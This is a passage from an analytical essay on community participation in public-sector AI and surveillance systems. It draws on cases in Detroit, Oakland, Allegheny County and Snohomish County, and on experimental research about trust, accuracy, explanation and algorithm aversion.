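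On September 29, 2020, the council voted to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, a community organiser, told members that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Council member James Tate said that crime victims wanted any available tool that might bring justice.

Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a criticism of racial surveillance as a preference, which it could then outweigh. Tate's answer didn't address the unequal burden Petty had described. But crime victims are also part of the affected community, and elected members have to weigh their interests too. The council had the power to refuse the contract but chose not to.

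Years of organising led to a local law in 2021, the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. In "exigent circumstances", however, the police may continue or expand surveillance without that approval. Petty objected that the police would define these circumstances and the council would approve extensions in closed session, which could let the police avoid the rule repeatedly.

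Some exception is reasonable, since police can't wait for next month's meeting to respond to a kidnapping. But the clause Petty described lets the agency that wants the technology decide when the rule applies. A narrower clause could list the qualifying emergencies, end each authorisation after a few days and require a public report afterwards.

### Oakland's commission

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre connected with the city's port. A later ordinance, amended in 2021, requires the commission to review any surveillance technology before the city acquires it. The council must consider the commission's recommendation and may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are protected. The city must also report each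 year on its use of surveillance. Twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed similar laws by 2021.

Oakland's elected city council holds the binding power. The commission gives advice, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, and the city council can reject it. But the city can't start using a technology while officials are considering the advice, or if the city council takes no action.

| | What the public could do | Who could refuse |
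|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Attend meetings, mostly for staff and organisations | The county agency |
| Detroit, 2020 | Speak at council hearings | The city council, when the contract came up for renewal |
| Detroit, since the 2021 ordinance | Speak at a hearing before deployment | The city council, except in emergencies |
| Oakland | Advise through a commission before purchase | The city council |

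The commission has struggled to get information. In 2021, Secure Justice, an advocacy group, sued the city, claiming that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission requested. The commission had nine unpaid members and no full-time staff to gather records and follow up. Commissioners need to know how the police use a system to judge whether its benefits outweigh its costs. Pandey and Saxena report that Oakland's law also has an emergency clause, which its organisers soon identified as a loophole.

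Pandey and Saxena don't report the most important facts about Oakland's results: how many technologies the council approved, changed, delayed or refused, and how long reviews took. Their argument that Oakland achieved real constraint rests mainly on the wording of its law.

Even a count of refusals could mislead. Suppose the council approved all 20 technologies it voted on. The commission might have accepted them unchanged, or it might have obtained stricter rules for 12 of them before the vote. The police might also have abandoned five other ideas because they expected a refusal. Researchers would need to follow each proposal from the first request and compare the drafts with the final rules. To measure the delay, they could compare the time from request to first use in Oakland with that in similar cities without a review. Until someone does this, Oakland's experience can't show whether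 binding review slows a police department much or improves its technology.

### How far the legibility trap explains these cases

Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind what they call Oakland's partial escape:

- The law gives someone the power to refuse before any particular consultation begins.
- The body that holds the agency to account is outside the agency and legally independent of it.
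- The agency has to justify the technology, and residents don't have to prove it harmful.
- The agency must account for its use every year.

These conditions are sensible, and residents established them through political organising, much as Scandinavian workers relied on their unions. But all four come from one city, so the comparison can't show which of them matter. Detroit, for instance, has required a council vote since 2021. If its results were similar to Oakland's, the independent commission might be adding little.

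Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases to show different forms of the problem, which is a reasonable way to develop an idea but can't establish how common the problem is. Their method also involves a lot of interpretation, since they coded how each document represents residents, what words it uses for their input and what it leaves out. They both coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often they had agreed, and they recommend that later studies do so.

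Pandey and Saxena's claims about missing input have weaker support than the rest. They say their documents include one by a community group for each case, but they list none for Allegheny, where the objection about poverty comes from academic research. For the Detroit vote, they rely on a report by WDET, a public radio station, rather than the council's minutes. That report includes Petty's objection, and their own summary says the record documented opposition to renewing the contract, which is very close to a demand that the city stop using the system.

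The simpler explanation that council members understood the demand and disagreed with it fits Detroit at least as well as the legibility trap does. Amsterdam's records also kept the Participation Council's demand to stop Smart Check, and officials still went ahead. The legibility trap would better explain a case in which decision-makers might have acted on an objection but never received it because of how staff summarised the meetings. Allegheny is the most likely of the three to fit, since the county's summary gives the number of meetings but not what people said at them.

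Pandey and Saxena say a single well-designed process would refute their argument if it produced "genuine community accountability" over a deployed public system without outside legal authority. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. Naming a test is useful, but the word "genuine" leaves room to dismiss almost any candidate. They also interpret Oakland's withheld documents as the trap moving to a new place, so both success and failure can count in the theory's favour. A stricter test would define accountability in advance, perhaps as a documented case in which residents' objection stopped a system or changed its purpose, and search a larger set of cities.

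Several of their recommendations are useful even if the theory is wrong. They want agencies to fund independent reviewers, publish demands not to deploy a system, and pass an annual review to keep using it. Funding reviewers would directly address the weakness of Oakland's commission.

### Participation at the agency's discretion

Allegheny's agency decided whom to invite and what to do with their answers. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, object to this kind of discretion even when an organisation uses it well. They compare people affected by an AI system to the subjects of a benevolent dictator, who may treat them kindly today but can stop tomorrow. Such power is arbitrary because it depends on the will of whoever holds it. A friendly workshop does not change this relationship if the developer can still exclude participants or ignore their views at any moment.

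The political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against this push for participation. In Maas and Moreno Inglés's summary, he says that participation takes money and time, can lead to worse decisions, and needs a strong justification such as coercion. On this view, AI is coercive only where the institution using it already is. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, which is also a form of coercion. That reply seems too broad, since people can't easily opt out of electricity or banking either.

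Public control over police and child-welfare agencies doesn't need a broad argument, because these agencies can already arrest people and seek the removal of their children. They answer to elected governments, but that control may not be enough. Detroit's council, for example, could not control a contract that the police signed without it in 2017. This is a strong reason to require a public vote before an agency buys an AI system, but a weaker reason to give residents a separate veto, because a nine-member commission of residents that could block a child-protection tool for any reason would also hold arbitrary power. Oakland largely avoids that problem by giving elected council members the final vote and setting out in law the test they must apply.

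Critics also worry that officials use consultation to legitimize decisions they have already made, which Maas and Moreno Inglés call participation-washing. Pandey and Saxena add that an agency can truthfully say it consulted the community and use that to present harm as something the community agreed to. For example, Allegheny's web page lists "community engagement" among the steps before the launch but doesn't identify who took part, so a reader could easily assume that families did.

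However, Pandey and Saxena offer no evidence that the meetings led anyone, such as a judge or an elected official, to scrutinise the tool less. Journalists, academics and civil liberties groups have scrutinised it a good deal.

They also argue that repeatedly giving testimony without getting a real answer harms people's sense that they can act politically. Petty said she was "beyond exhausted" after years of organising. The harm is plausible, but one person's account can't show how common it is or distinguish it from the disappointment of losing a vote.

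### Legal duties to consult

Maas and Moreno Inglés quote two recitals of the European Union's AI Act that mention consultation in cautious terms. Recitals are introductory passages that explain a law's purpose but don't create duties by themselves. Under Recital 65, providers choosing how to manage risks should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant". Under Recital 96, organisations using high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders" when they assess the impact. Neither recital would stop a provider or a public agency from deciding that consultation was unnecessary.

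Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to require participation, though they accept that the law can't specify the right people for every hospital and police force. They propose adding a trained, independent person to each design team to advise on whom to include and check what developers do with the input. Developers would have to disclose what participants said and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. These rules would make it harder for developers to ignore participants, but would not let participants refuse a system. The independent person would need secure funding from someone other than the developer.

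Allegheny's opponents have turned to US federal disability law. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities, lost custody of their baby daughter in 2021 after doctors treated her for dehydration. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, their lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told them "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. But Rittenhouse and colleagues say caseworkers can't see the score.

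Frank filed a disability discrimination complaint with the Justice Department and says the department opened an investigation in 2023. The department declined to comment. Robyn Powell, a law professor, argues that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids screening criteria that single out disabled people. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's builders, replied that every child-welfare risk assessment she knows of includes parents' mental health and substance use, even those that people fill in by hand.

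An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group describes such choices of data as policy decisions, according to the MacArthur Foundation. The analysis also found that families could not amend past records. The Hackneys sued the county and six of its employees in February 2024, according to WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station. A court can examine whether the county discriminated against them, but they sued five years after the county had decided on the tool's basic design.

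## Whether participation makes people trust and accept a system

Supporters of participatory design say that involving the affected community can make people trust a system. This claim covers people in very different positions. A claimant who spent several evenings arguing about a benefits model's threshold may trust the model because of those meetings. Most claimants will only hear that a panel existed, if they hear of it at all. The caseworkers who have to use the model may ignore its output whatever the claimants think. Evidence about one of these groups is a poor guide to the others, and the largest experiments study people who only hear about participation.

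### The wider public

In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 3,000 people in Germany, in samples that matched the adult population by age, gender and region. Each respondent made ten choices. In the version about policing, they could pick one of two algorithms for predicting burglaries in their municipality, or say they wanted neither. The algorithms differed in four ways:

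- how many of every 100 burglaries they predicted (5, 10 or 15)
- whether stakeholders had no involvement, gave their opinions, or were asked to consent to the algorithm's use
- whether only the software company knew how the algorithm worked, the police also understood its general logic, or independent experts tested it
- whether it cost each household €6, €12 or €18 a year

This method, conjoint analysis, uses people's choices to estimate how much each feature matters to them. It is useful because people may say everything is important when asked directly.

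Involvement and transparency both made respondents more likely to choose an algorithm, but effectiveness mattered most. In the first of two studies, transparency was worth about as much as predicting another 4.5 burglaries in 100. The estimates also show how often people would prefer one algorithm to another that predicts *d* fewer burglaries in 100 but is otherwise the same (leaving out those who want neither):

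share preferring the better algorithm = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15*d*))

About 66% of people would choose an algorithm with an advantage of 4.5 burglaries, and 82% would choose one with an advantage of 10. The first figure implies that about two people in three would also choose a transparent algorithm over an equally effective opaque one. The second study repeated the policing choices and added an algorithm that predicts skin cancer, with similar results. Involvement again had a positive effect, but a smaller one than transparency.

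German respondents viewed an algorithm no more favorably when stakeholders were asked for their consent than when they were asked only for their opinions. Arnstein's ladder and most of the criticism of participatory design depend on this distinction between decision power and consultation. If the German public is typical, an agency that only wants approval from people outside the process has little reason to go beyond consultation.

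The result has little bearing on justified legitimacy. The survey suggests that the public probably wouldn't notice how much power stakeholders had, but stakeholders may be entitled to that power anyway. Two of the researchers, Georg Wenzelburger and Pascal König, had previously argued that stakeholder involvement could address a "legitimacy gap" in public algorithms, according to TU Kaiserslautern's *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making*. König and colleagues conclude that public demand is too weak to protect accountability and that firm rules are needed.

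The survey probably also made effectiveness look too attractive. Respondents saw only the share of burglaries each algorithm predicted, which is its recall. Police can raise recall by flagging more streets, but this also produces more false positives, and respondents saw no figure for those. They were also choosing a service that would protect their own homes or health. König and colleagues acknowledge that people whom an algorithm has harmed may care more about how it works. Amsterdam's benefit recipients might well have given involvement more weight if they had been choosing between versions of Smart Check.

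People can also care who makes a decision even when the decision is the same. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read about the European Union's annual budget and saw the same chart of planned spending. Some read that politicians had decided the budget, some that an AI system had, and the rest that politicians had approved the AI system's suggestions. On five-point scales, the budget decided by AI alone scored 0.49 points lower than the politicians' budget on whether citizens had a say, and 0.35 points lower on both the fairness of the procedure and acceptance of the decision. When politicians approved the AI system's suggestions, only the score for citizens' say was significantly lower, by 0.26 points.

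Keeping elected politicians in charge therefore preserved most of the perceived legitimacy. However, the panel was not representative, and even the politicians' budget scored only 1.90 out of 5 for how much say citizens had. The experiment also compared human decisions with AI decisions, and *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) makes the same comparison for energy policy. That comparison is separate from the question of whether the people affected helped to design the AI.

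A chance to be heard in one's own case does seem to help. In two experiments in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, people thought proceedings were less fair before an AI judge than before a human one. Giving litigants a hearing narrowed the gap, and so did making the AI judge's decisions easier to interpret. But the human judge's advantage came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether litigants had a say. This fits the German survey, in which people cared most about results. The experiments also support hearings and appeals more directly than they support design panels, because a benefit claimant can use a hearing to correct a mistake in their own file.

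### Two citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

A survey respondent has a few seconds to weigh accuracy against something else. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe what people chose after five days of evidence and discussion. Two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, each with 18 members chosen to resemble the English population. Each juror received £500. They heard from experts, questioned them, and voted on which of three AI systems to use in four situations:

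| Votes for | Diagnosing strokes | Matching kidneys to patients | Shortlisting job applicants | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as human experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than human experts | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two health scenarios, nearly everyone chose the most accurate system. In criminal justice, 28 of the 36 jurors gave up some accuracy to get an explanation, and 15 preferred a system that would do worse than human experts. The sceptics' assumption that people want the most accurate system therefore holds only in some settings. However, the juries were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for a share of the power to decide.

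The jurors gave sensible reasons for treating the settings differently. They thought a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one in rehabilitation. They also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice. For stroke diagnosis, they thought speed and accuracy could save lives, and that doctors don't usually explain how they reached a diagnosis. One juror compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". That comparison leaves out patients who weren't matched, and they have more reason to ask why.

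Thirteen jurors said it was very or fairly important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would provide one. An agency that had asked only whether people valued explanations could easily have concluded that the public would reject the most accurate system.

The strong contrast between health and criminal justice is hard to reconcile with the German survey, in which people made similar trade-offs for policing and skin cancer. The results may differ because the German algorithm predicted where burglaries would happen, whereas the juries considered decisions about individual offenders. Longer discussion may also have brought out differences that people miss in a quick survey. Or the witnesses may have influenced the votes. As van der Veer and colleagues point out, the health witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke support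 worker, while the other scenarios had recruitment staff and criminal justice experts. The juries did not hear from any rejected applicants or former prisoners.

The two juries didn't always agree. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. Both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators, so a city that convened only one jury could have received a clear recommendation or none, depending on which 18 people it happened to select.

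The organisers also invented the accuracy levels to offer a clear choice. In practice, a simple model that people can understand is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, so nobody has to choose. McGrath (2021) reanalysed the juries' findings in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* and interpreted them as more ambivalent than the official report had, partly because explanations take different forms. The votes are therefore good evidence that people's willingness to give up accuracy for an explanation depends on the setting, but they don't show how much accuracy people would give up in a real system.

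### People who take part

Participation can reduce trust as well as increase it. One food-rescue volunteer in WeBuildAI trusted the charity less after seeing the staff's models. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a laboratory study with the same lead author as WeBuildAI, examined how people's views of an algorithm change as they learn about it and gain control over its results.

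In the study, 71 people in 23 groups divided up snacks and drinks that they could keep. Each person gave points to the items they wanted, and an algorithm from Spliddit, a public website, shared the items out. Participants rated the fairness of the result when they first saw it, after an explanation that showed everyone's points, and after they had a chance to change it. For this last step, they tried out changes individually and then discussed them as a group.

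The explanation reassured some people and upset others. In an invented example, Ana gives 600 points to chocolate, 300 to crisps and 100 to a drink, while Ben gives 300, 200 and 500. The algorithm looks for the division with the highest product of the two people's points:

| Division | Ana's points | Ben's points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets chocolate and crisps, Ben gets the drink | 900 | 500 | 450,000 |
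| Ana gets chocolate, Ben gets crisps and the drink | 600 | 700 | 420,000 |

It chooses the first division. Ben might have been content with his favourite item until he saw that Ana had received 900 points' worth. He might also think that the second division is fairer because it is more equal. The written description of the rule had not bothered one participant in the study, but he objected to the algorithm on these grounds after seeing its results.

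Being able to change the result had a more consistent effect. Only 5 of the 23 groups (22%) changed it, but afterwards every group thought the allocation was fair. Some participants had tried to find a better division and failed, which is a good reason to accept the original one. Others learned why someone wanted an item, for example as a snack for a flight.

This experiment is the most encouraging evidence that control makes participants see a system as fairer, but it was small and the stakes were low. All the groups went through the stages in the same order, and no comparison group discussed the result without being able to change it, so the discussion alone might have raised the ratings. People sharing snacks also have much less to lose than claimants facing an investigation, and they could all sit in one room and renegotiate the outcome, which isn't possible for a benefits office with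 thousands of applicants.

Larger groups are also more likely to contain people who disagree about what fairness requires. In the San Francisco case that Robertson and Salehi describe, the school district wanted diverse classrooms, while a council of African American parents wanted good schools close to home. Two parents could call the school assignments unfair and want opposite changes. The average fairness score could rise because a change satisfied one group while making the other less satisfied, so a project should report each group's scores separately.

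König and colleagues found no consistent differences by age, gender, personality or knowledge of algorithms in how survey respondents traded effectiveness against involvement and transparency. But they didn't compare people who stood to gain from a particular algorithm with people who stood to lose.

### Staff who have to use the tool

Uptake depends on staff, who often reject algorithms that forecast better than they do. In a survey of 183 clinical psychologists published in 2009, only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions. People can lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have also seen it outperform a human, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion.

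A small amount of control reduces people's aversion to algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how well 20 high school students had done in a mathematics test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants had access to a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using the model unchanged and relying on their own forecasts. Others could adjust each of its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, or replace 10 of its 20 predictions with their own.

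People who could modify the model were considerably more likely to choose it, which made their forecasts more accurate. People's adjustments often make a model worse, but greater use of the model can outweigh that loss, as in the earlier example of the two benefits tools. Someone who moved every prediction 10 percentiles in the wrong direction would raise the average error from 17.5 to at most 27.5 percentiles, and most people would raise it by much less.

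In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to people's choices. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control but had no strong desire for more. This is useful to an agency that wants staff to use a model without changing it much. The German public was similarly indifferent between consultation and consent. Both findings suggest that limited influence can gain most of the acceptance that greater influence would.

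In a replication reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 65 of the 88 people who could adjust a model's predictions chose to use it (73.9%), compared with 47 of the 92 who could not adjust them (51.1%). Calculated from these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 9 to 37 percentage points, so the effect of being able to adjust predictions is probably real but could be modest.

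The replication also tested the hypothesis that explaining how the model works would have a similar effect. Of those who received the explanation, 63.9% used the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. This gap could easily be due to chance, but with only 180 participants, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of 18. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, argue that information about public AI is useful when people can act on it. That would help explain why control worked better than explanation here, though they did not test this conceptual argument in an experiment.

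These experiments support giving control to the person who uses a forecast. They provide no evidence that caseworkers will follow a model more often because claimants helped design it. The two kinds of control could conflict if claimants want strict limits on a model and caseworkers want to override those limits. Whether staff should have such control also depends on how they would use it. Allegheny's screeners made decisions more equal by race than the score alone would have, but Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own.

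The participants in these laboratory studies were also not experienced professionals. A caseworker may have better reasons than a student to disagree with a model, or may be more confident in bad reasons. An agency could test this by letting staff in some randomly chosen offices adjust a score within limits while staff in other offices receive it unchanged, then comparing how often they use the score and what share of their decisions are correct.

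### Trust that a system hasn't earned

Critics of participation object that it can make people trust a bad system. Several of the same experiments support this concern.

In the German survey, some respondents saw only algorithms that detected 5% to 15% of burglaries or skin cancers, and others saw only algorithms that detected 85% to 95%. The first group was no more inclined to reject the algorithms than the second. Respondents could tell which of two algorithms was better but had little idea of what counted as good. König and colleagues conclude that policymakers have considerable freedom to present an algorithm as effective. If a city consults residents only on versions of a poor model, they may approve the best one without realising how poor it is.

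Self-interest can also distort judgements of fairness. In another online experiment, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour. This effect was larger than the drop in ratings when they were told that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. A panel of people who have benefited from a system may therefore be poor judges of its fairness to others.

Control raises people's opinion of an algorithm as well as their willingness to use it. In the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts thought more highly of its performance than people who could not. The algorithm did forecast better than they did, so their higher opinion was useful. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a bad algorithm, but the feeling of control could plausibly make people trust that one too.

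Taking part can also shift the blame for a bad result onto the participants. After seeing how their points had led to the allocation, some of the people dividing snacks decided that any unfairness was their own fault. Others found it hard to complain because they could see from the numbers that they had received a highly ranked item. Lee and colleagues warn that whether this shift is desirable depends on how well the algorithm performs. If a claimants' panel helped set a threshold, its members might feel responsible for the families wrongly investigated, even though the agency had chosen the model, the data and the range of thresholds they could consider. Lee and colleagues also warn that designers who learn that openness lowers fairness ratings may hide results from the people who do worst.

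People may distrust a system that deserves more trust. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that people may see a process as unfair even when it meets an objective standard of fairness. But low trust can also be a useful warning, as it was when Amsterdam's Participation Council distrusted Smart Check. If the city had judged the consultation by how much trust it created, it would have counted that warning as a failure.

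A better measure is whether participation helps people tell good systems from bad ones. Researchers could take two versions of a benefits model, one of which they know makes many more mistakes, and randomly assign claimants to help test one of them or only to read a description of it. Suppose these are the shares of claimants who say they trust the model:

| | Read a description | Took part, and trust rises regardless of quality | Took part, and trust follows quality |
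|---|---|---|---|
| Better version | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Worse version | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| Average | 55% | 70% | 55% |

In the middle column, participation raises trust in both versions by 15 points, so claimants are no better at telling them apart. In the last column, the gap in trust between the versions grows from 10 points to 40. A survey that reported only average trust would show a benefit from the first process and none from the second, although only the second would protect claimants from a bad model.

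For staff, the equivalent test is how often they follow a tool when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Researchers who study AI advice use the term "appropriate reliance" for following good advice and rejecting bad advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) examines how people who overestimate their own competence may fail to rely on an AI system when they should. Participation could improve reliance or worsen it. Caseworkers who helped test a model might learn where it fails, or they might become attached to it because they helped make it.

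None of the experiments described here varied both participation and the real quality of a system to see whether people trusted better systems more. The German survey came closest, since it varied both involvement and effectiveness, but respondents were told how effective each algorithm was, which claimants and caseworkers usually have to work out for themselves. The test would be fairly cheap to run on old applications, where a mistaken prediction can't deprive anyone of benefits. Investigators would need to have established the right answers independently, and researchers would need to tell participants afterwards which version they had seen.

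## Who takes part, and what participation costs in time, money and scale

Claimants can help test or design a benefits model only if they have free time. Those who do may want different things from the system than those who don't, and it may affect them differently. An agency therefore influences the result when it decides whom to invite, how much time to ask for and what to pay.

### Four ways of choosing participants

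| Method | Who tends to be missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | People who never hear of it, or have no time for it | Low, but the agency has to correct for who answered |
| Standing council | People who can't commit to regular meetings | Members' time over several years, plus staff support |
| Intermediaries | People whom no organisation knows | Staff time at the organisations |
| Random selection | People who decline the invitation | Recruitment, payment, facilitators and venues |

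An open call tends to attract people with a professional interest. When the kidney network asked the public to weigh its criteria, most respondents worked at transplant hospitals. A standing council can learn how an agency works and return to a subject, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did with Smart Check, but its members become less typical of claimants as they gain experience.

Some participants are intermediaries, who speak for affected people without being among them. In WeBuildAI, food pantry staff represented the people they serve. In Allegheny County, service providers and advocacy groups attended meetings, but the participant lists include no families.

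There are good reasons to consult intermediaries such as welfare advisers, who have seen hundreds of cases and can criticise the benefits office without risking their own benefits. But advisers meet only people who seek advice. If most of those people are appealing against a decision, advisers will know a lot about wrongful refusals and little about people who gave up on the form. Their employers may also depend on the benefits office for funding.

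An agency could test an intermediary's judgement fairly cheaply. It could ask the adviser to predict how claimants would answer a few questions, such as whether they would accept a check of their bank records, and then put those questions to a small random sample of claimants. People can misjudge even those they work with. The food charity's staff, for example, had wrongly assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives.

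In the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues reviewed, researchers usually recruited the participants, often through organisations. They mostly reached people who would use the system or who produced its data. A benefit claimant is usually neither, because the caseworker uses the model and the data comes from old files. Some projects left out people who were hard to engage or less directly connected to the tool, such as the patients of health workers who would use it. Many projects didn't document recruitment in detail, so it is hard to tell who was left out.

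### Who has time to take part

Participation that costs no money can still favour people who are already better off. *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* (Garg, 2025) gives the example of New York City, which let residents request new street trees. Between 2015 and 2024, richer neighbourhoods made more requests relative to their population. Neighbourhoods more vulnerable to heat, which need shade most, made fewer. The city no longer takes requests and now prioritises the most heat-vulnerable areas.

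Complicated choices have a similar effect. New York families choose from more than 800 high school programmes, and those who can afford it often pay consultants for help. Garg and colleagues found that many students could have got into better programmes no further from home than the ones they were assigned. Among the most competitive students, the gap between the programmes they were assigned and the better ones they could have got into was almost twice as large for Black and Hispanic students as for Asian and white students. Differences in how students applied explained much of it.

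Unlike these systems, a design panel still benefits people who stay at home if those who attend want the same things. The risk that they want different things is greatest when free time itself affects what people want. Suppose the benefits office could reduce false positives by asking every claimant to upload documents each month. Someone with two jobs might find this much harder than someone with free afternoons.

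Suppose an office invites 5,000 claimants with little free time and 5,000 with plenty to join a panel of 40. If 1% of the first group and 5% of the second accept, it gets 50 and 250 volunteers. A random draw would then select about 7 people with little time, although they make up half of those invited. Balancing the panel by age and district would not correct this unless age and district were correlated with free time. If childcare and more convenient hours raised the first group's acceptance rate to 3%, about 15 of the 40 would have little time.

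Unequal participation doesn't always distort the result. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, turnout is sometimes 5% or lower, but Garg reports mixed findings on whether this skews who gets the money. He recommends using the information participants provide while guaranteeing everyone else an adequate service. The benefits office could correct the errors that claimants report and also check a random sample of decisions in every district, including those where few people complain. Garg accepts that such guarantees may leave the most active participants with less, and that what counts as adequate is a political choice.

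### The Snohomish County assembly

Snohomish County, in the Seattle area, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025, its council voted 3–1 to use a civic assembly to help set rules for AI in county government, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). In a civic assembly, randomly selected residents study a question and make recommendations. Civic Genius, part of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the county's assembly.

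The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes how the organisers sent 15,000 letters to random addresses and then drew a representative sample from the people who responded. They also delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address, according to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. (Greene Barrett wrote this account in partnership with Civic Marketplace, whose chief executive spoke at the assembly.)

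Of the 40 residents selected, Greene Barrett reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* mistakenly gives 40 as the number who deliberated. Losing 11 of 40 people can undo some of the balance that the draw created. The draw also couldn't include anyone who ignored the invitation letter. Democracy International reports that 3% to 10% of people accepted invitations to a European Union citizens' panel, even when recruiters went door to door. DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, says in *Where can I learn more about Citizens’ Assemblies?* that young people, rural residents and people with lower socio-economic status are among those less likely to accept.

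The members met over three weekends in May and June 2026. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they questioned experts and learned that the county already used several AI tools, including Microsoft Copilot, licence plate cameras and software that helps emergency call staff decide what to ask. Hillary Moralez, a member, complained that the county had made many of its decisions about these tools without asking residents. Members later acted out scenes, such as a caller having a heart attack trying to explain the emergency to an AI operator, and then drafted rules.

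Of more than 50 recommendations, 35 reached the 80% support needed to pass. Members wanted the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI, have a person check any algorithmic decision that harms someone, and create an oversight board that includes residents. The only unanimous recommendation was to use AI only where it is the best solution.

With 29 people voting, a recommendation needed 24 votes to pass. A recommendation that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace an entire department or type of job, received 79%, which would be 23 votes, one too few. The 11 people selected but absent could easily have changed that result.

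A debate about error rates shows how hard it is to write a general rule for technical performance. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit closer to 5%. The benefits model in the first section was wrong in 14% of cases, so it would meet only the first limit. The useless version that flagged nobody was wrong in only 10%, so a limit of 12% would rule out the working model and allow the useless one. A better rule would set separate limits for false positives and missed cases, and the right limits would differ between a benefits office and an emergency call centre.

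The organisers also limited what members could discuss. Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist, said facilitators were dismissive when people raised the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, replied that the facilitators had to focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. Members couldn't question county staff either, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Their absence probably made it harder to write rules that suited the county's work.

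### What the assembly cost and what the county adopted

Each participant received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which is below Washington State's minimum wage. The organisers also provided childcare. The 29 people who finished received $14,500 in total and contributed about 1,160 hours, which is consistent with New America's figure of more than 1,000.

Payments to participants are usually a small part of an assembly's cost. Five foundations supported the Snohomish assembly, but neither Greene Barrett nor KNKX gives its total cost. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that an assembly in Fort Collins, Colorado, had a $150,000 city budget and was worth nearly $500,000 once private support and volunteered staff time were included. One in Petaluma, California, cost $450,000 over five weekends. If Snohomish's assembly cost between $150,000 and $500,000, payments to participants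 made up 3% to 10% of the total. Doubling them would have added little to the total and might have retained more participants.

Assemblies can cost less. *Frequently asked questions*, from the British participation charity Involve, suggests £20,000 to £30,000 for the participant costs of a local assembly of about 50 people over 32 hours. That covers recruitment and a gift of about £75 a day for each person, but facilitators and other items cost extra.

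Many participants are unpaid, including Oakland's privacy commissioners and the volunteers who labelled Chicago police complaints. By contrast, Kim and colleagues gave each researcher they interviewed a $50 gift card for an hour's conversation. An agency that pays benefit claimants for taking part has to make sure the payment doesn't reduce their benefits.

It's not clear that the county has adopted any of the assembly's recommendations, and public reports since July don't show that any has become county law. The Herald reported in January that the council was expected to say which proposals it would implement and why. In June, Jared Mead, a council member who supported the assembly, said that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation, but that filing them away would be a disappointment (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). The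 council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). The assembly is good evidence that people with very different views of AI can agree on rules, but it has not yet shown that their agreement changes how a government uses AI.

### Does participation slow projects down?

The assembly took about 11 months from the council's vote to the final recommendations. It doesn't seem to have delayed any AI system, because the county kept using its tools throughout. Consultation can run alongside a project in this way, but giving participants the power to decide is more likely to cause delay, because the project has to wait for their decision. Even then, it's hard to say how much of a delay participation caused. The kidney formula took ten years to change, but legal problems and data preparation accounted for some of that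 time.

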